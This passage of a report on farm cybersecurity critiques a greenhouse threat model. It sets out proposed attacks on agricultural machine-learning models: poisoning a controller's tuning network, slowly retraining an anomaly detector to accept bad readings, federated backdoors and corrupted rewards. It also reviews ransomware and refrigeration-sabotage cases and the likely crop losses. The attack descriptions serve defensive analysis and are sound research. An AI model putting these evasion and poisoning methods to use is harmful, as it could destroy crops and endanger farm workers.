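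He went through the parts with STRIDE and found 123 threats. Tampering was the most common kind, with 28, and repudiation the least common, with 15. A total in this range was to be expected from the method, since 25 parts and six kinds of threat make 150 combinations. Many entries are probably versions of the same problem, because a false reading counts as a separate threat for each type of sensor.

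Vakhnovskyi scored the threats with DREAD and classed 47 as critical, 48 as high, 27 as medium and one as low. Because more than three-quarters are in the top two classes, the scores are little help to a grower choosing what to fix first. Small differences in judgement can also change a threat's class. A threat is critical if it scores 40 or more, but only ten scored at least 46, so an analyst who scored every threat six points lower (slightly more than one point per question) would have classed ten as critical instead of 47. Vakhnovskyi acknowledges that the scores are subjective. He had planned a review by outside experts, but it wasn't finished before publication.

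Two of the threats Vakhnovskyi describes share the highest score, 48. In one, an attacker manipulates the air in a growing room, which could endanger workers. In the other, an intruder replaces the model that the cloud service sends to every site. Neither requires skill at misleading a model. An intruder who can replace the model doesn't need to mislead it. Most of the communication methods that connect greenhouse sensors and equipment also don't check who sent a message, so someone already on the network may be able to send commands directly. Vakhnovskyi says existing technology could deal with all ten of the highest-scoring threats.

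The platform's design also limits how far the list applies elsewhere. A greenhouse that uses fixed rules, for example, has no learned controller to attack. Vakhnovskyi notes that other vendors' products may have weaknesses that this one lacks. His estimates of how quickly crops would fail and what they are worth rely heavily on cannabis, which is a poor guide to food crops.

Vakhnovskyi calls his threat model the first comprehensive one for this kind of farming. In 2020, Cho, Kang and colleagues had listed 126 threats to smart greenhouses and drawn four attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps. Vakhnovskyi says this work didn't cover cloud services or machine learning, but he credits it to the wrong researchers. He also misattributes Al Asif and colleagues' farm model. These mistakes don't affect his own analysis, though an outside review might have caught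 them.

### Five proposed attacks on machine learning

Vakhnovskyi's main contribution is five attacks on the platform's machine-learning components. He calls them new, though they combine known attacks with facts about greenhouses. He didn't carry out any of them, so there are no success rates to compare with those from the leaf and patch experiments.

One attack targets the way the controller tunes itself. Many industrial controllers calculate how hard to heat, cool or ventilate with the formula

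u = Kₚ · e + Kᵢ · ∫ e dt + K_d · de/dt

where e is the gap between the target and the sensor reading. Kₚ sets the response to the present gap, Kᵢ the response to the gap's accumulated total, and K_d the response to how fast it is changing. With badly chosen values, the controller overcorrects and the temperature swings back and forth. On this platform, a small neural network keeps adjusting the three values. An attacker would feed it slightly false readings until it settled on values close to instability. Everything would look normal until an ordinary disturbance, such as an open door, set off the swings.

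This idea adapts research by Jagielski and colleagues on poisoning regression models, which predict numbers. Vakhnovskyi says their method applies directly to his network, but it would need at least some changes, because they worked on linear models trained on a fixed dataset, while his network is nonlinear and learns continuously. He also says the tuning network is mathematically guaranteed to be stable. False readings might break the assumptions behind that guarantee, but he doesn't show that they would.

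Another attack targets the anomaly detector, the software that raises an alarm when readings differ from what it has learned is normal. The platform uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a set of readings x and then tries to rebuild it as x̂. It has learned to rebuild normal readings well, so it raises an alarm when

‖x − x̂‖ > τ

where τ is a chosen limit. The detector retrains on recent data because plants grow and seasons change. An attacker could exploit this by changing the readings so gradually that each retraining accepts a little more as normal. In arbitrary units, a detector with a limit of 2 would catch a sudden shift of 6, but might miss six shifts of 1 with a retraining after each. Once it had learned to accept bad conditions, the attacker could cause them without an alarm.

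Vakhnovskyi bases this attack on ones that Erba and colleagues developed against water-treatment systems. Theirs was an evasion attack, in which the attacker disguised readings so that an already trained detector would miss them, whereas Vakhnovskyi's attacker corrupts the training itself. As a defence, he proposes keeping a second detector that never retrains after installation. It would catch the gradual shift, but would probably also raise false alarms as the crop and the seasons changed.

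Another attack spreads a backdoor between sites. The platform learns settings at one facility and passes them to others. Vakhnovskyi argues that a compromised site could send an update that makes the shared model misbehave only under unusual conditions. The attack combines a federated-learning backdoor by Bagdasaryan and colleagues with a "clean-label" method by Turner and colleagues, in which every poisoned example has a correct label and so looks normal when checked. A greenhouse group might have only 5 to 30 members, so one compromised site could sway the shared model, as in the earlier example of ten farms.

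Robust averaging would help here too. Vakhnovskyi says no greenhouse platform uses it, but his survey of vendors doesn't list how they combine updates, or whether they do so at all. The tuning network may also be too small to hold a backdoor that leaves its ordinary behaviour unchanged. It has seven inputs, three hidden units and three outputs, which normally means only 36 adjustable numbers, while the networks Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked with have millions.

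The platform also uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different settings and learns from a score called the reward. Here the reward is higher when energy use is low and the climate is stable, and an attacker could corrupt it so that the program gives stability too little weight. Suppose the program minimises energy cost plus instability. Setting A has an energy cost of 10 and an instability of 1, for a total of 11. Setting B has 8 and 4, for a total of 12, so the program chooses A. If an attacker halves the weight on instability, the totals become 10.5 and 10, and the program switches to B. The energy bill falls, and the crop may decline too slowly for anyone to connect its decline with the lower bill.

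Ma and colleagues had already studied this type of attack on reinforcement learning in general. In a greenhouse, the attack would be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake, because a developer who undervalued stability would get the same result. Tzachor and colleagues describe a similar accident, in which a system rewarded only for short-term yield overuses fertiliser. Regular checks of crop quality would reveal either problem, though detection could take weeks.

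### Can a growing schedule be an adversarial attack?

In the fifth attack, which Vakhnovskyi calls "adversarial agronomic schedules", an attacker writes a schedule for water, nutrients or light. Every value is within its accepted range, so the anomaly detector does not flag the schedule, but the combination harms a particular variety at a particular stage of growth. Vakhnovskyi describes this as the first adversarial machine-learning attack in which the "classifier" being fooled is a living organism.

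A plant isn't a classifier, however, and nothing has fooled it. It responds to bad growing conditions as any plant of its kind would. The comparison with image attacks is clearer when written as a search. The attacker looks for a schedule s that maximises the harm

H(s), subject to D(s) ≤ τ and lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ

where D is the detector's anomaly score, τ is its alarm limit, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the accepted limits for each setting. In an attack on a leaf photograph, the quantity to maximise is a model's error. Here it is damage to the crop, and the only model in the problem is the detector D.

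This therefore counts as adversarial machine learning only if the attacker misleads a model. If a harmful schedule would normally set off the alarm and the attacker adjusts it until it doesn't, that is an evasion attack on the detector. If the schedule would never have set off the alarm, this would be sabotage by someone who knows the crop well, because the detector was trained only to flag unusual readings and was correct that there were none. The attacker could also trick a learned planner into choosing the schedule, but Vakhnovskyi doesn't describe this.

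An experiment could distinguish these cases by testing the detector on harmful schedules before and after an attacker adjusts them. Vakhnovskyi reports no such test and no trial on plants. The attacker would also need enough access to change the growing schedule, and a person with that access could do faster damage in simpler ways. The method's main advantage for an attacker is that the loss would look like a grower's mistake.

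This weakness in the detector matters even without an attacker, because a grower can also choose a bad combination of normal settings. Vakhnovskyi suggests judging the whole schedule by how plants are likely to respond and using cameras to check that the crop is growing as expected. The camera's model could also be vulnerable to the image attacks described earlier, but an attacker would then have to mislead it while keeping the other readings normal.

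### Why publish a list of attacks?

Vakhnovskyi released his full list of threats because he agrees with Kohnfelder and Shostack that published threat models help defenders more than attackers. He says the threats all come from publicly documented weaknesses or from analysis of the design, and none is a previously unknown flaw in a specific product. He withholds customers' names, site locations and network addresses.

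Kohnfelder and Shostack reject the usual objection that publishing a list of threats gives attackers a roadmap, because determined attackers make their own. They cite Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's Natanz nuclear facility even though the site's operators presumably kept its details secret. They argue that if publishing a threat seems dangerous, the product probably has a real weakness that its maker should fix rather than hide. Buyers can also use the list to compare products and decide what extra protection they need.

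This argument is strongest when the maker can fix the weakness quickly, but greenhouse equipment often stays in use for a long time. According to Vakhnovskyi, one Dutch company stopped selling its main greenhouse computer in January 2026, but existing units will run for another 15 to 20 years with fewer and fewer security updates. Kohnfelder and Shostack recognise that older products are the difficult case, but say customers should still know about the problem so they can plan to upgrade. A grower who can't afford to upgrade could at least disconnect the controller from the internet. Kohnfelder and Shostack leave the testing of their claims to later research, so their paper can't settle how often publication helps an attacker first.

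### One recorded vulnerability across ten vendors

Vakhnovskyi also looked at the public security records of ten companies that sell greenhouse and indoor-farm control systems. He found only one entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known software flaws. It concerned weak protection of stored passwords in a product from the Dutch company Priva. Outside researchers had reported the flaw through a Dutch disclosure institute in 2022. None of the ten companies paid outsiders to report flaws, and none was certified under IEC 62443, the main security standard for industrial control systems.

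A single entry could mean that the products are safe or that hardly anyone has examined them. The expected number of recorded flaws is roughly

number of flaws × chance that someone finds and records each one

Two flaws with a 50 percent chance each give an expected total of one, and so do 100 flaws with a 1 percent chance each. A grower can't tell from the count alone which case is closer to the truth. Kohnfelder and Shostack similarly note of security incidents that severe flaws can go undetected for years because no attacker has looked for them.

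The other evidence suggests that few people have looked for flaws. Vakhnovskyi found no public penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, for any of the vendors apart from Priva, whose record he discusses separately. Building-control systems, which use some of the same communication methods, have hundreds of recorded flaws, and their makers have established ways for outsiders to report them. These systems are also far more widespread and attract more researchers, so one can't infer from their record how many flaws a greenhouse controller contains. Some vendors may have commissioned private tests. Flaws in cloud services can also go unrecorded, because the company can fix them without any action by customers.

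Vakhnovskyi has a commercial interest in the comparison because his company sells this kind of system and isn't among the ten vendors. Anyone can check the CVE count, but his conclusion that the industry is a decade behind building controls is a competitor's opinion. Regulation may provide better evidence. Kohnfelder and Shostack expect the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act to require many technology makers to document their security risks from late 2027, and four of the ten vendors are Dutch.

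Those documents may still contain little information about the machine-learning components. CVE entries mostly record software flaws like the one in Priva's product, and rarely cover a detector that has gradually learned to accept bad readings. A vendor could fix every listed flaw and still sell a model that nobody has tested against deliberately misleading inputs.

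## Recorded attacks on farms and food companies

Criminals have locked the computers of meatpackers and grain cooperatives, and saboteurs have warmed supermarket refrigerators by remote control. None of the cases below was an attack on a machine-learning model, but they help in judging the risk of such attacks because they show which weaknesses real attackers choose and how much food a successful attack destroys.

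### Counting the attacks

*A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Food and Agriculture Sector* (Kulkarni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compiles 30 cases from July 2011 to April 2023, using FBI notices, company statements and press reports. The review found 34 attacks but grouped them by victim, so three breaches at the seed company Monsanto count once. Its definition of agriculture includes shops and restaurants, and none of the first ten victims it lists was a farm. Five of the ten, including Target and Wendy's, had personal or payment-card data stolen. Three were hit by ransomware, in which criminals encrypt or steal a company's files and demand payment. In the other two cases, malware disabled computers at the snack maker Mondelez, and a flood of internet traffic stopped orders at a German food delivery service.

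One of the Monsanto entries is a 2014 breach that, according to Kulkarni and colleagues, exposed customers' card details and employees' data. They write that it "affected specialized seed-planting equipment" and about 1,300 farmers, which could be mistaken for an attack on machinery. But they describe no other harm, and the farmers were customers of the division that sold the equipment.

The thirty attacks are documented cases and can't be used to calculate a rate. Kulkarni and colleagues note that companies sometimes keep attacks quiet to protect their reputation and finances, and that the FBI withholds some victims' names. They also cite yearly reports by the telecoms company Verizon, which list 397 security incidents in the sector between 2015 and 2023, including many that never made the news.

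The Food and Ag-ISAC, an industry group through which companies share warnings about threats, publishes the most regular figures. Its *State of the Threat* (2026), published in August, reports 295 ransomware incidents in 2025 and 227 in the first seven months of 2026, up 62 percent from 140 in the same months of 2025. Compared with a year earlier, incidents fell from 68 to 52 in January and February 2026 but rose from 54 to 143 in April to July. December 2025 had 80, more than a quarter of that year's total.

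The same group's earlier report, summarised in Johnson's *Food and ag sector weathers more ransomware attacks* (2026), gave a different figure for 2025, 265. The group has revised other counts too. Its latest figures differ from those in AgFunderNews' *Ransomware attacks on food and ag expected to rise* (2025) and The Record (2025).

| Period | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | 212 | 206 |
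| February 2025 | 35 | 37 |
| All of 2025 | 265 | 295 |

The extra 30 are most likely attacks that the group learned of after its first report. According to The Record, it gathers cases from public websites, criminals' sites on the dark web, its members and similar groups in other industries. Criminals may not name a victim until long after the attack. The August report still gives a 29 percent increase for 2025, which matches the older figures of 206 attacks in 2024 and 265 in 2025. An increase from 206 to 295 would be 43 percent. Either the group kept the percentage from its earlier report, or it also raised its count for 2024 to about 229.

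Better tracking explains part of the long-term rise. Johnson quotes the Food and Ag-ISAC as attributing the growth in ransomware across all industries to both better detection and "a genuine escalation". The group also considers most of the attacks opportunistic. Criminals scan for exposed systems and attack whichever vulnerable organisation they find, so the totals are weak evidence that anyone is trying to disrupt food production. The totals would include an attack on a crop model only if it came with a ransom demand.

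### Ransomware and lost food

The best-known case began at the end of May 2021, when ransomware hit JBS, the world's largest meat company. JBS closed all its American beef plants and stopped slaughtering in Australia. Four days after discovering the attack, it announced that all its plants were running again and said it had lost less than one day's production. It paid the attackers $11 million, although it said most of its plants were operating by then.

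The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a more serious disruption. Its *Grocery Store Attacks Highlight a Growing Food Safety Concern* (2026) attributes a supply shortage and a 25 percent spike in meat prices to the attack. US wholesale beef prices had already been climbing for weeks as restaurants reopened after pandemic closures, so the attack probably didn't cause the whole increase. GAO also writes that JBS and two later victims stayed shut until someone paid a ransom, which doesn't match JBS's account of its recovery.

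An attack on Dole in 2023 temporarily closed production plants and cost the company $10.5 million. In 2026, intruders reached production-related systems at Fairlife, a dairy company owned by Coca-Cola, and its American plants stopped while Coca-Cola investigated. GAO doesn't say how many tons of food were lost in either case. Closing a plant doesn't always waste food. A meatpacker can slaughter cattle a few days late, but dairy cows need milking every day and raw milk soon spoils.

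Mondelez recovered much more slowly than JBS. Kulkarni and colleagues report that malware locked 1,700 of Mondelez's servers and 24,000 of its laptops in June 2017 and crashed the software that scheduled deliveries. The company took weeks to recover and lost around $180 million. By contrast, Agromart, a Canadian fertiliser and seed supplier, kept trading by hand during a ransomware attack in May 2020. The ability of staff to work without computers seems to matter as much as the number of computers that fail.

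In September 2021 a group called BlackMatter demanded $5.9 million from NEW Cooperative, which buys grain and supplies feed in Iowa. The cooperative took its systems offline just as the harvest was starting. It warned the attackers that about 40 percent of American grain production ran on its software and that 11 million animals depended on it for their feed schedules. It had reason to stress these numbers because BlackMatter had promised not to attack critical infrastructure. Staff turned to manual methods to receive grain and send out feed, and the attack led to no widely reported loss of crops or animals. Public accounts do not make clear when the cooperative fully recovered.

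A Swiss case reported in 2024 is closer to what an attack on a farm model might do. Criminals encrypted the data from a dairy farmer's milking robot and demanded about $10,000. The robot kept milking, but the farmer could no longer see its readings on his cows. During this time a calf died inside its mother, and he eventually had to have the cow put down. He thought the data would have warned him earlier. He didn't pay the ransom, and estimated his total cost, including a new computer and the vet, at about 6,400 francs.

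The warning might not have saved either animal. The attackers had also removed information rather than falsified it, and the farmer knew it was gone. If they had changed the readings to make a sick cow look healthy, he would have had less reason to check her himself.

### What outsiders have done with tractors

Security researchers have shown that they could get into tractor makers' systems, without harming any farm. In 2021 a researcher known as Sick Codes and several others reported flaws in the online services of Deere and its competitor CNH. They said the flaws in Deere's services could have exposed farmers' data and given an intruder extensive access. Deere disputed this, saying the reported flaws hadn't allowed access to customer accounts or crop data.

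The following year, Sick Codes took over a Deere tractor display and ran a video game on it. He had physical access to the unit and spent months working on its circuit board, so this did not show that someone could do it over the internet. An intruder who controlled the manufacturer's software updates could replace the weed-detection model on many machines, as in Vakhnovskyi's scenario for greenhouses, or simply disable the sprayers.

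A theft in 2022 showed that farm machinery can be disabled remotely. CNN reported that Russian soldiers took machinery worth nearly $5 million from a Deere dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and moved some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya. When the thieves tried to use the harvesters, they found that the machines had been locked remotely. The lock hindered the thieves, and any harm to food production came from the theft. But an intruder with the same access could lock machines that farmers need, with effects similar to those of accidental satellite-navigation outages that have stopped planting.

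### Warm refrigerators across Europe

The most destructive attacks on food in 2026 affected food that had already left the farm. On the night of 11 October, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cites the broadcaster BFMTV's count of about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. *Hackers target fridges across Europe* (Information Age, 2026) gives a later figure of up to 700 stores. Losses could reach several million euros, according to industry sources in *Cyberattack on refrigeration systems hits French supermarkets* (Xinhua, 2026). If losses totalled five million euros across 700 stores, each store would have lost about 7,000 euros on average.

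A second wave followed on 1 and 2 November. Coker (2026), in *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe*, lists affected retailers in nine countries, from Portugal to Estonia, and reports temperatures as high as 50°C. The Irish chain SuperValu cleared chilled and frozen food from 13 stores as a precaution. Information Age reports that the attack affected about 40 Delhaize stores in Belgium and Luxembourg and seven of Coop's roughly 800 stores in Sweden. Coop said soon after the attack that the problem was fully contained, though replacing stock and repairing equipment may have taken longer. These reports do not give a total for the food lost in the second wave. GAO writes that the European attacks also caused fires.

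The controllers follow settings entered by staff or technicians, and the attackers changed those settings directly. BFMTV identified the French equipment as older controllers from Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, and retailers in several countries used similar equipment. Tzachor and colleagues' warning about farms that depend on a few shared platforms therefore fits these attacks well, even though the controllers used no machine learning.

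Staff at some stores might not have seen the rising temperatures on their screens. Martin describes earlier research by the security company Claroty, which showed that a compromised controller could stop cooling while still reporting normal temperatures. Claroty also found more than 2,700 of these controllers exposed to the internet. Nobody has established whether the attackers used the same flaws. An anomaly detector that relied on falsified temperatures would raise no alarm, however well trained it was, but a separate thermometer in the cabinet would show the real temperature.

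The attackers apparently prepared well in advance, since Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) reports that they probed the systems weeks earlier. After the first wave, French companies had a chance to disconnect their equipment, and Infosecurity Magazine reported in mid-October that the number of exposed Danfoss controllers in France had dropped by 71 percent. This may be why the lists of countries hit in the second wave don't include France, although the attackers may have had other reasons to choose new targets.

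In early November, no group had claimed responsibility. *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (DomainTools Investigations, 2026), published on 13 November, reports that France has since attributed attacks to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It also covers claims by NoName057(16), a pro-Russian hacking group. By then the targets included German and Romanian retailers, British meat-processing plants and three facilities of the French blood service. If France is right, the attacks it attributes to Iran are a documented example of a state sabotaging food supplies by computer. However, experts interviewed in *After the freezer hacks* (Morrison, 2026) thought a single incident was unlikely to cause widespread food shortages.

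### AI and the search for software flaws

Old equipment has become riskier because AI has made software flaws much easier to find. In August the Food and Ag-ISAC reported that new entries in the CVE catalogue were running about 46 percent ahead of projections for 2026, and attributed this to AI-assisted searches. Attackers exploited only about 1 percent of the roughly 48,000 flaws disclosed in 2025, but the group says it is unclear whether that share will stay low.

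Companies also have less time to fix flaws. The Food and Ag-ISAC reports that code showing how to exploit a flaw once took days to write and now takes hours. Food companies can't always respond that fast, because they can't stop a processing line during harvest to install an update, and the maker of an old controller may no longer provide one. The group therefore advises companies to concentrate on the flaws attackers are likely to use and the equipment they can reach.

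These are ordinary software flaws, so the counts don't show how often attackers mislead models.

### What the government auditors found

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, published on 19 November 2026, examined how well the US government helps the food and agriculture sector defend itself. A 2021 defence law sets 16 requirements for the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration. GAO found that the two agencies had met most of the parts that concern cybersecurity, but had only partly met or not met five requirements on sharing information and preparing for emergencies.

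In practice, the agencies hadn't run an exercise for a cyberattack on the sector since 2024, and weren't sharing threat information in real time with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates federal cyber defence. A national exercise could show whether officials know whom to call when hundreds of shops lose refrigeration on the same night, though it wouldn't stop someone from breaking into a milking robot.

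*Federal agencies missing opportunities to help protect food sector from cyber threats* (Geller, 2026) also reports that the agencies blamed a shortage of money and people. Industry groups told GAO that layoffs and staff turnover had disrupted their work with the government, and one said its main contact had left. GAO wants the agencies to assess whether they can shift resources from other work or need more. The Cipher Brief describes a bill that would require the Department of Agriculture to run a food-emergency exercise every year and study cyber threats every two years, with $1 million a year for both.

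In a separate, earlier recommendation that covers attacks on models, GAO asked the Department of Homeland Security to improve its guidance on assessing AI risks in critical industries, which include food and agriculture. As of February 2026, the department expected to finish at the end of March 2027, according to GAO. Until then, agencies may lack a common way to judge how likely an attack on a farm model is and how much damage it could do.

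### Which rules apply

No US federal law sets general cybersecurity standards for farms or farm machinery. The FDA requires larger food plants to plan against deliberate contamination meant to cause widespread harm, but exempts farms. Publicly traded companies, including Deere, must tell investors about cyberattacks that materially affect them. A 2022 law requires CISA to make critical-infrastructure companies report serious incidents, but the agency's 2024 draft rules would exempt most small businesses, and so most farms.

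The European Union regulates more of the supply chain. Its NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large food processors and wholesalers to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents, but generally doesn't cover businesses that only grow crops or raise animals. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. From January 2027, new machinery rules will require makers to protect safety-related software and data from tampering, though tractors come under a separate law.

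Only the EU's AI Act specifically covers adversarial machine learning attacks. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. Software that stops a driverless machine when a person is in the way might qualify as high-risk, but a weed detector that only decides where to spray or a phone app that diagnoses leaf disease probably wouldn't. The duties for AI built into machinery also don't apply yet. A company can therefore sell a weed detector in Europe or the United States without testing it against adversarial patches.

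### Why attacks on models may be missing from the record

An empty record is strong evidence only if people would notice and report the attacks. Suppose there have been N attacks on farm models, each with the same chance r that someone recognises it and makes it public. The chance of finding no recorded case is then

(1 − r)ᴺ

If each attack had a 50 percent chance of being recorded, ten attacks would leave no record only about one time in 1,000. If the chance were 1 percent, 100 attacks would leave no record 37 percent of the time. Ransomware attacks are fairly likely to be recorded because the criminals announce themselves to the victim and often to the public. A perturbation that makes a diseased leaf look healthy is probably less likely to be recorded, because it succeeds only while nobody notices it.

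Public collections of AI failures can also miss attacks that nobody recognized. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies on people to submit cases and draws mostly on news reports. A farmer who blamed rain for crop damage caused by an attack would have no reason to report it.

Attacks on farm models may really be rare. Few people have the skill to carry one out, and fewer still have a reason to damage crops. Defenders could test this by putting decoy farm systems online, with a model, a camera feed and ordinary controls, and recording what intruders do. If intruders nearly always encrypt the files or change the settings and ignore the model, that would support the idea that such attacks are rare. But decoys would miss an employee or neighbour who used a printed patch to fool a camera, so manufacturers' confidential incident files would be useful too.

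Another plausible explanation is that attackers see little money in it, since an attack that goes unnoticed is little use for extortion. If so, the exceptions should be attacks where a wrong output pays directly, such as a false insurance claim. Insurers could check for these by taking a random sample of claims that a model had assessed from photographs and having someone inspect the fields, which would have to happen before the farmer replanted or harvested.

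The state saboteurs who warmed refrigerators in Europe earned no known ransom, so a purely financial explanation doesn't fit their attacks. The attacks suggest that saboteurs also prefer simple methods. These attackers spoiled food within hours by changing a setting, and didn't need to study a model or wait for a crop to fail.

Farmers may also have mistaken attacks for bad weather or ordinary model errors. Weather is easier to rule out, since it should also reduce yields on neighbouring farms that don't use the model. To tell an attack from an ordinary error, an investigator could compare the installed model with the maker's original, using a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If the two match, the investigator could slightly resize or compress the stored images and run them through the model again. Mistakes caused by a small perturbation may disappear, while those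 caused by a dirty lens would probably remain. Some of Wu and colleagues' patch attacks failed when the team rotated or resized the patch.

If engineers examined 300 randomly chosen, unexplained failures and found no attack, they could be 95 percent confident that attacks cause less than about 1 percent of such failures. That assumes their tests would catch every attack. If the tests caught only half, the limit would be about 2 percent.

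The engineers would need the original images and a copy of the model that was running at the time. A farmer may not discover a loss until harvest, months after the sprayer passed, and by then the machine may have overwritten its images and installed a newer model. Sprayer makers would have to keep a sample of the images and a copy of the model until the end of the season.

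## How a wrong output becomes a lost crop

A wrong output destroys a crop only if a person or machine acts on it, the mistake goes unnoticed until it is too late to correct, and the plants can't recover. A model that fails in nine of ten attacks may therefore cause no crop loss, while one bad setting in a greenhouse can destroy a whole crop.

### The chain as a multiplication

Suppose somebody attacks a disease-diagnosis app that growers use across a region. The share of the region's harvest that they lose is roughly

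L = a · w · u · y

Here a is the share of the crop area whose growers rely on the app, and w is the share of their diagnoses that the attacker makes wrong. Of those wrong diagnoses, u is the share that nobody catches in time, and y is the share of yield that a missed treatment costs. With invented values of 20, 50, 30 and 20 percent,

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.006

so the region loses 0.6 percent of its harvest. The whole loss falls on 3 percent of the land, where growers lose a fifth of their crop. The example also assumes that every field has a disease that needs treatment. If only a quarter of the fields did, the regional loss would be 0.15 percent.

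Halving any of the four factors halves the loss, but the factors differ in how much they can change. The table shows how the loss changes when one factor rises to its limit and the others stay the same.

| Factor | Value in the example | Regional loss if this factor alone rises to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Area relying on the app | 20% | 3.0% |
| Diagnoses made wrong | 50% | 1.2% |
| Errors not caught in time | 30% | 2.0% |
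| Yield lost per missed treatment | 20% | 3.0% |

A perfect attack would only double the loss, whereas full adoption of the app would multiply it by five. Growers have the most control over how many errors they catch. If they missed 3 percent of the wrong diagnoses instead of 30 percent, the regional loss would fall to 0.06 percent without any change to the model. But the growers who rely most on an app may be the least able to recognise a disease, so the share of missed errors has to be estimated from the app's users, not from farmers in general.

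Sharing one model concentrates losses in a few years more than it changes their average. Suppose growers in a region use 20 different apps, each covering 1 percent of the area and each with a one-in-20 chance of a successful attack each year. On average, attackers hit one app a year and the region loses 0.03 percent of its crop. If these growers all use a single app with the same one-in-20 chance, the region loses nothing in most years and 0.6 percent in about one year in 20, which gives the same long-run average.

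A shared failure can also raise the other factors. Untreated fields can infect their neighbours, which increases the yield lost on each farm. A grower who asks a neighbour to check the diagnosis on the same app gets the same wrong answer. But when a fault affects hundreds of farms at once, growers are more likely to realise that the cause isn't on their own land.

### What a missed disease costs

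A missed treatment costs the difference between two harvests:

y = loss without treatment − loss with treatment on time

If a blighted field would lose 35 percent of its yield untreated and 10 percent with prompt spraying, a missed diagnosis adds 25 percentage points to the loss. If the grower notices a week later and the field loses 18 percent, the delay adds 8 points. A missed diagnosis adds nothing to the loss when no treatment works, or when the disease arrives too late in the season to affect yield.

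Delaying treatment increases crop losses because many diseases spread faster as more of the crop becomes infected. Suppose a fungus covers 1 percent of the leaf area and doubles every four days. It covers 4 percent after eight days and 16 percent after 16 days, though growth slows as healthy leaves run out. Spraying on day eight could protect most of the remaining leaves but wouldn't restore the dead ones.

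The best-known global figures on crop disease come from *The global burden of pathogens and pests on major food crops* (Savary, Willocquet and colleagues, 2019), which covers 137 diseases and animal pests of five crops.

| Crop | Yield loss in the least affected region | Global yield loss | Yield loss in the worst affected region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 24.6% | 30.0% | 40.9% |
| Maize | 19.5% | 22.5% | 41.1% |
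| Wheat | 10.1% | 21.5% | 28.1% |
| Soybean | 11.0% | 21.4% | 32.4% |
| Potato | 8.1% | 17.2% | 21.0% |

These are expert estimates, not field measurements. Over three months, 219 crop-health specialists in 67 countries gave 989 answers about how often a particular disease or pest reduces yields in their area, and by how much. An earlier global assessment, based largely on pesticide trials, had similar figures for four of the crops but a much higher one for potato losses, 32 percent.

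Luo and colleagues warn that attacks on diagnosis models could cause huge economic losses. They cite the survey for yield losses of 10.1 to 41.1 percent, but that range omits the survey's low estimate of 8.1 percent for potatoes. Their own experiments did not measure yield loss.

These averages shouldn't be used in the formula as the loss from a missed diagnosis, because each combines dozens of diseases and pests, while an altered photograph usually hides one. Late blight, one of the most damaging potato diseases, causes estimated yield losses of 3.2 percent in north-west Europe and 8.1 percent on the Indo-Gangetic Plain in South Asia. The estimates also measure what farmers lose despite their current treatments, so they don't show how much a treatment saves.

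An average can also be far too low for the field in question. Savary and colleagues adjusted each reported loss for how often it happens, how widely the disease spreads, and whether farmers use pesticides or resistant varieties. Take a disease that destroys 40 percent of the yield where it strikes, appears every other season, spreads widely, and affects a crop that farmers regularly spray. With the survey's weights, its average contribution would be about

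40% × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 7%

A grower whose field has the disease this year could still lose 40 percent. The right value for y comes from trials that compare treated and untreated plots of the same crop with the same disease, at the stage when the grower would have sprayed.

### Weeds left standing and crops sprayed by mistake

Weeds could take more of the world's harvest than diseases or pests if farmers did nothing. *Developments in precision weed management systems for precision agriculture* (Cardoso-Monteiro and Christensen, 2025) cites potential losses of 34 percent to weeds, 18 percent to pests and 16 percent to pathogens. *Performance simulation of real-time vision-based variable rate precision spraying* (Yao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that untreated weeds can destroy an entire crop. It also presents $26.7 billion a year as the actual loss in American and Canadian corn, but that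 figure is an estimate of what would be lost if weeds were left uncontrolled.

An attack on a camera-guided sprayer would leave only some of the weeds alive. If it spared the weeds on 5 percent of a field and they took 34 percent of the yield there, the whole field would lose 1.7 percent of its yield. The loss could be smaller in a dense crop. Cardoso-Monteiro and Christensen explain that most weeds struggle to compete with cereals and corn, though a few species can still do serious harm. Vegetables compete poorly, so their growers try to remove every weed. The same missed area could do much more harm in lettuce than in wheat.

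Timing also matters. In a dense crop, a low dose of herbicide on young weeds can be enough for the crop to outgrow them. A few weeks later, the crop's leaves overlap and cameras have more trouble finding low-growing weeds beneath them. A grower who notices the surviving weeds early can spray again, but one who trusts the sprayer's weed map may not check for them. As in the Arkansas soybean trial, the yield may also hold up in the first year while the surviving weeds leave many seeds in the soil.

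When a sprayer mistakes the crop for a weed, there is almost no time to correct the error, because the nozzle opens a fraction of a second after the camera takes its picture. The damage depends on whether the crop tolerates the product. A soybean variety bred to tolerate glyphosate will survive, and the farmer wastes only the chemical. Yao and colleagues warn that glyphosate can injure crops without that tolerance even when it only drifts in from elsewhere. A badly steered mechanical hoe can also cut the crop and cause significant yield loss. Wheat can partly fill a small gap by growing extra shoots, but a grower who loses a lettuce plant has one fewer head to sell.

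### Water, fertiliser and greenhouse faults

Soil delays the damage from an irrigation error, which gives growers time to notice it. A field that misses one watering may recover fully, although drought during flowering can permanently reduce the number of grains or fruits. Overwatering deprives roots of oxygen, and the damage grows with each day the soil stays soaked. A grower who sees pale leaves early can add more nitrogen, but can't remove an excess from the soil.

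Many greenhouse crops grow without soil, so a pump failure can hurt them much sooner. Vakhnovskyi estimates how long plants in four growing systems last before damage begins.

| Growing system | Time to damage after irrigation stops |
|---|---|
| Aeroponics (roots hang in misted air) | Minutes |
| Nutrient film (a thin stream runs past the roots) | 2–4 hours |
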